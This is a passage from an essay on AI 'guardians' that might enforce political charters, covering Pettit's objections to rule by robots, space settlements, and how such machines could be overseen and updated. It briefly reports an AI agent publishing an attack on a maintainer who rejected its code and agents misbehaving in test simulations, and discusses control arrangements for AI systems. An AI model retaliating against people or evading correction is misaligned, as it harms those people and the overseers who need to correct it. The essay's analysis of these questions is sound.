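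Charters also contain conflicting principles. A guardian might have to choose between a zone's right to run its own schools and a child's right to learn that she can leave. Anthropic gave twelve leading models from four companies scenarios in which two values conflicted, and found many cases in which the models behaved differently from one another. Two guardians with the same charter could therefore disagree about whether to let the army in.

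AI agents can also act against people without anyone ordering them to. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind. In simulations designed to look for misconduct, agents from several companies could still misbehave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to report how closely their models follow their published rules. A zone would need more than the ruler's own report, including the right to test the machines that actually guarded it.

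### Pettit on rule by robots

Better engineering might solve these problems but leave a political one. Pettit considers a robot without a will of its own that governs exactly as citizens might wish. He objects that it could not keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests changed. He also objects that, unless later generations could reconsider the arrangement, they would be subject to the will of those who installed the robot.

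The first objection is weaker against a guardian than against a ruler. A machine that only refuses to invade a zone does not have to write tax laws or decide what schools should teach. It needs to understand some new situations, such as a weapon nobody had imagined when the charter was written, but legislators could do the rest.

The second objection applies to both. Two hundred years after the founding, the zone's boundary might cut a growing city off from its water supply, and nobody alive would have agreed to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI-backed agreements could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. A charter could avoid this by letting the centre and the zone change the terms together, as Finland and Åland can. But consent can be coerced, as when Kosovo's assembly gave its consent with tanks outside, so the guardian would have to judge whether a zone had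 agreed freely, and its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as pressure.

Pettit also rejects rule by virtuous people, because they can always lose their virtue. He grants that this objection would have less force against rulers who could not become corrupt, but calls the idea of such rulers fantastical. A machine that reliably kept its principles would make the idea less fantastical. People under its protection would no longer depend on its continuing goodwill, though they would still depend on the choices of whoever built it.

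### Settlements in space

Distance might protect dissidents without anyone having to keep a promise, but Mars is probably not far enough. A radio message from Earth arrives in about 3 to 22 minutes, and a government that could supply a colony there could also send police.

Other stars are more promising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade. It also suggests that star systems may be fairly easy to defend, in which case a settlement that arrived first could keep its independence. Orders from the centre would take years to arrive, but the centre could send loyal AI systems with the first probes to enforce its rules. The settlement would therefore be outside the centre's control only if its founders chose their own AI systems.

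A settlement of this kind would do little for someone the police were about to arrest. The first probes need not carry living people, just information and the machinery to start a new civilisation. The settlement could still give people on Earth another society to compare with their own, if their government let them receive broadcasts from it.

The settlers might also be worse off than the people they left. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued since 2008 that settlements beyond the Earth would be prone to tyranny, because people there cannot breathe without equipment. Whoever controls the oxygen has a power over the inhabitants that no government on Earth has over its people. A dissident cannot escape and live outside the settlement, and officials can defend almost any rule as a safety measure. Cockell's remedies include many separate producers of oxygen. That would help within a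 settlement, but a person who wanted to leave it would still need someone to provide a ship.

### Who guards the guardian

If a machine protects the zones, somebody has to be able to correct its mistakes. But anyone who can update it can also make it stop protecting the zones. If nobody can update it, the zones are safe from the ruler but still exposed to the machine's mistakes.

Adding a second guardian to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to watch the second. Guardians that check one another in a circle may work better than a chain. Three systems from different makers could each check one of the others, and an update could require keys from the centre, the zone and an independent court, so that no single holder could approve it alone. The arrangement would still fail if all the holders wanted the same thing, or if the three systems shared a flaw because their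 makers had trained them in similar ways. The calculation about four leaders in an authoritarian wave also applies to these systems.

### Locks that work both ways

A machine that can keep a border open permanently can also keep it closed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. A founder who wanted to protect the right to leave would have to develop nearly the same technology as one who wanted to abolish it, and a successor or a thief might then use that technology to stop people from leaving.

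Communities could also misuse a treaty bot. The founders of a sect might ask one to enforce their children's membership, and it would keep doing so even when the children grew up and begged to leave.

One way to reduce the danger is to make a machine guardian's refusals permanent but not its powers. It might refuse for ever to help anyone hold a person who wants to leave, yet have no authority to do anything else. People could not easily use such a machine to keep others in. But it would also refuse to help stop a man carrying a plague, or a father taking a child away from her mother. Somebody would need the power to make exceptions, and anyone who had that power could use it to close the border.
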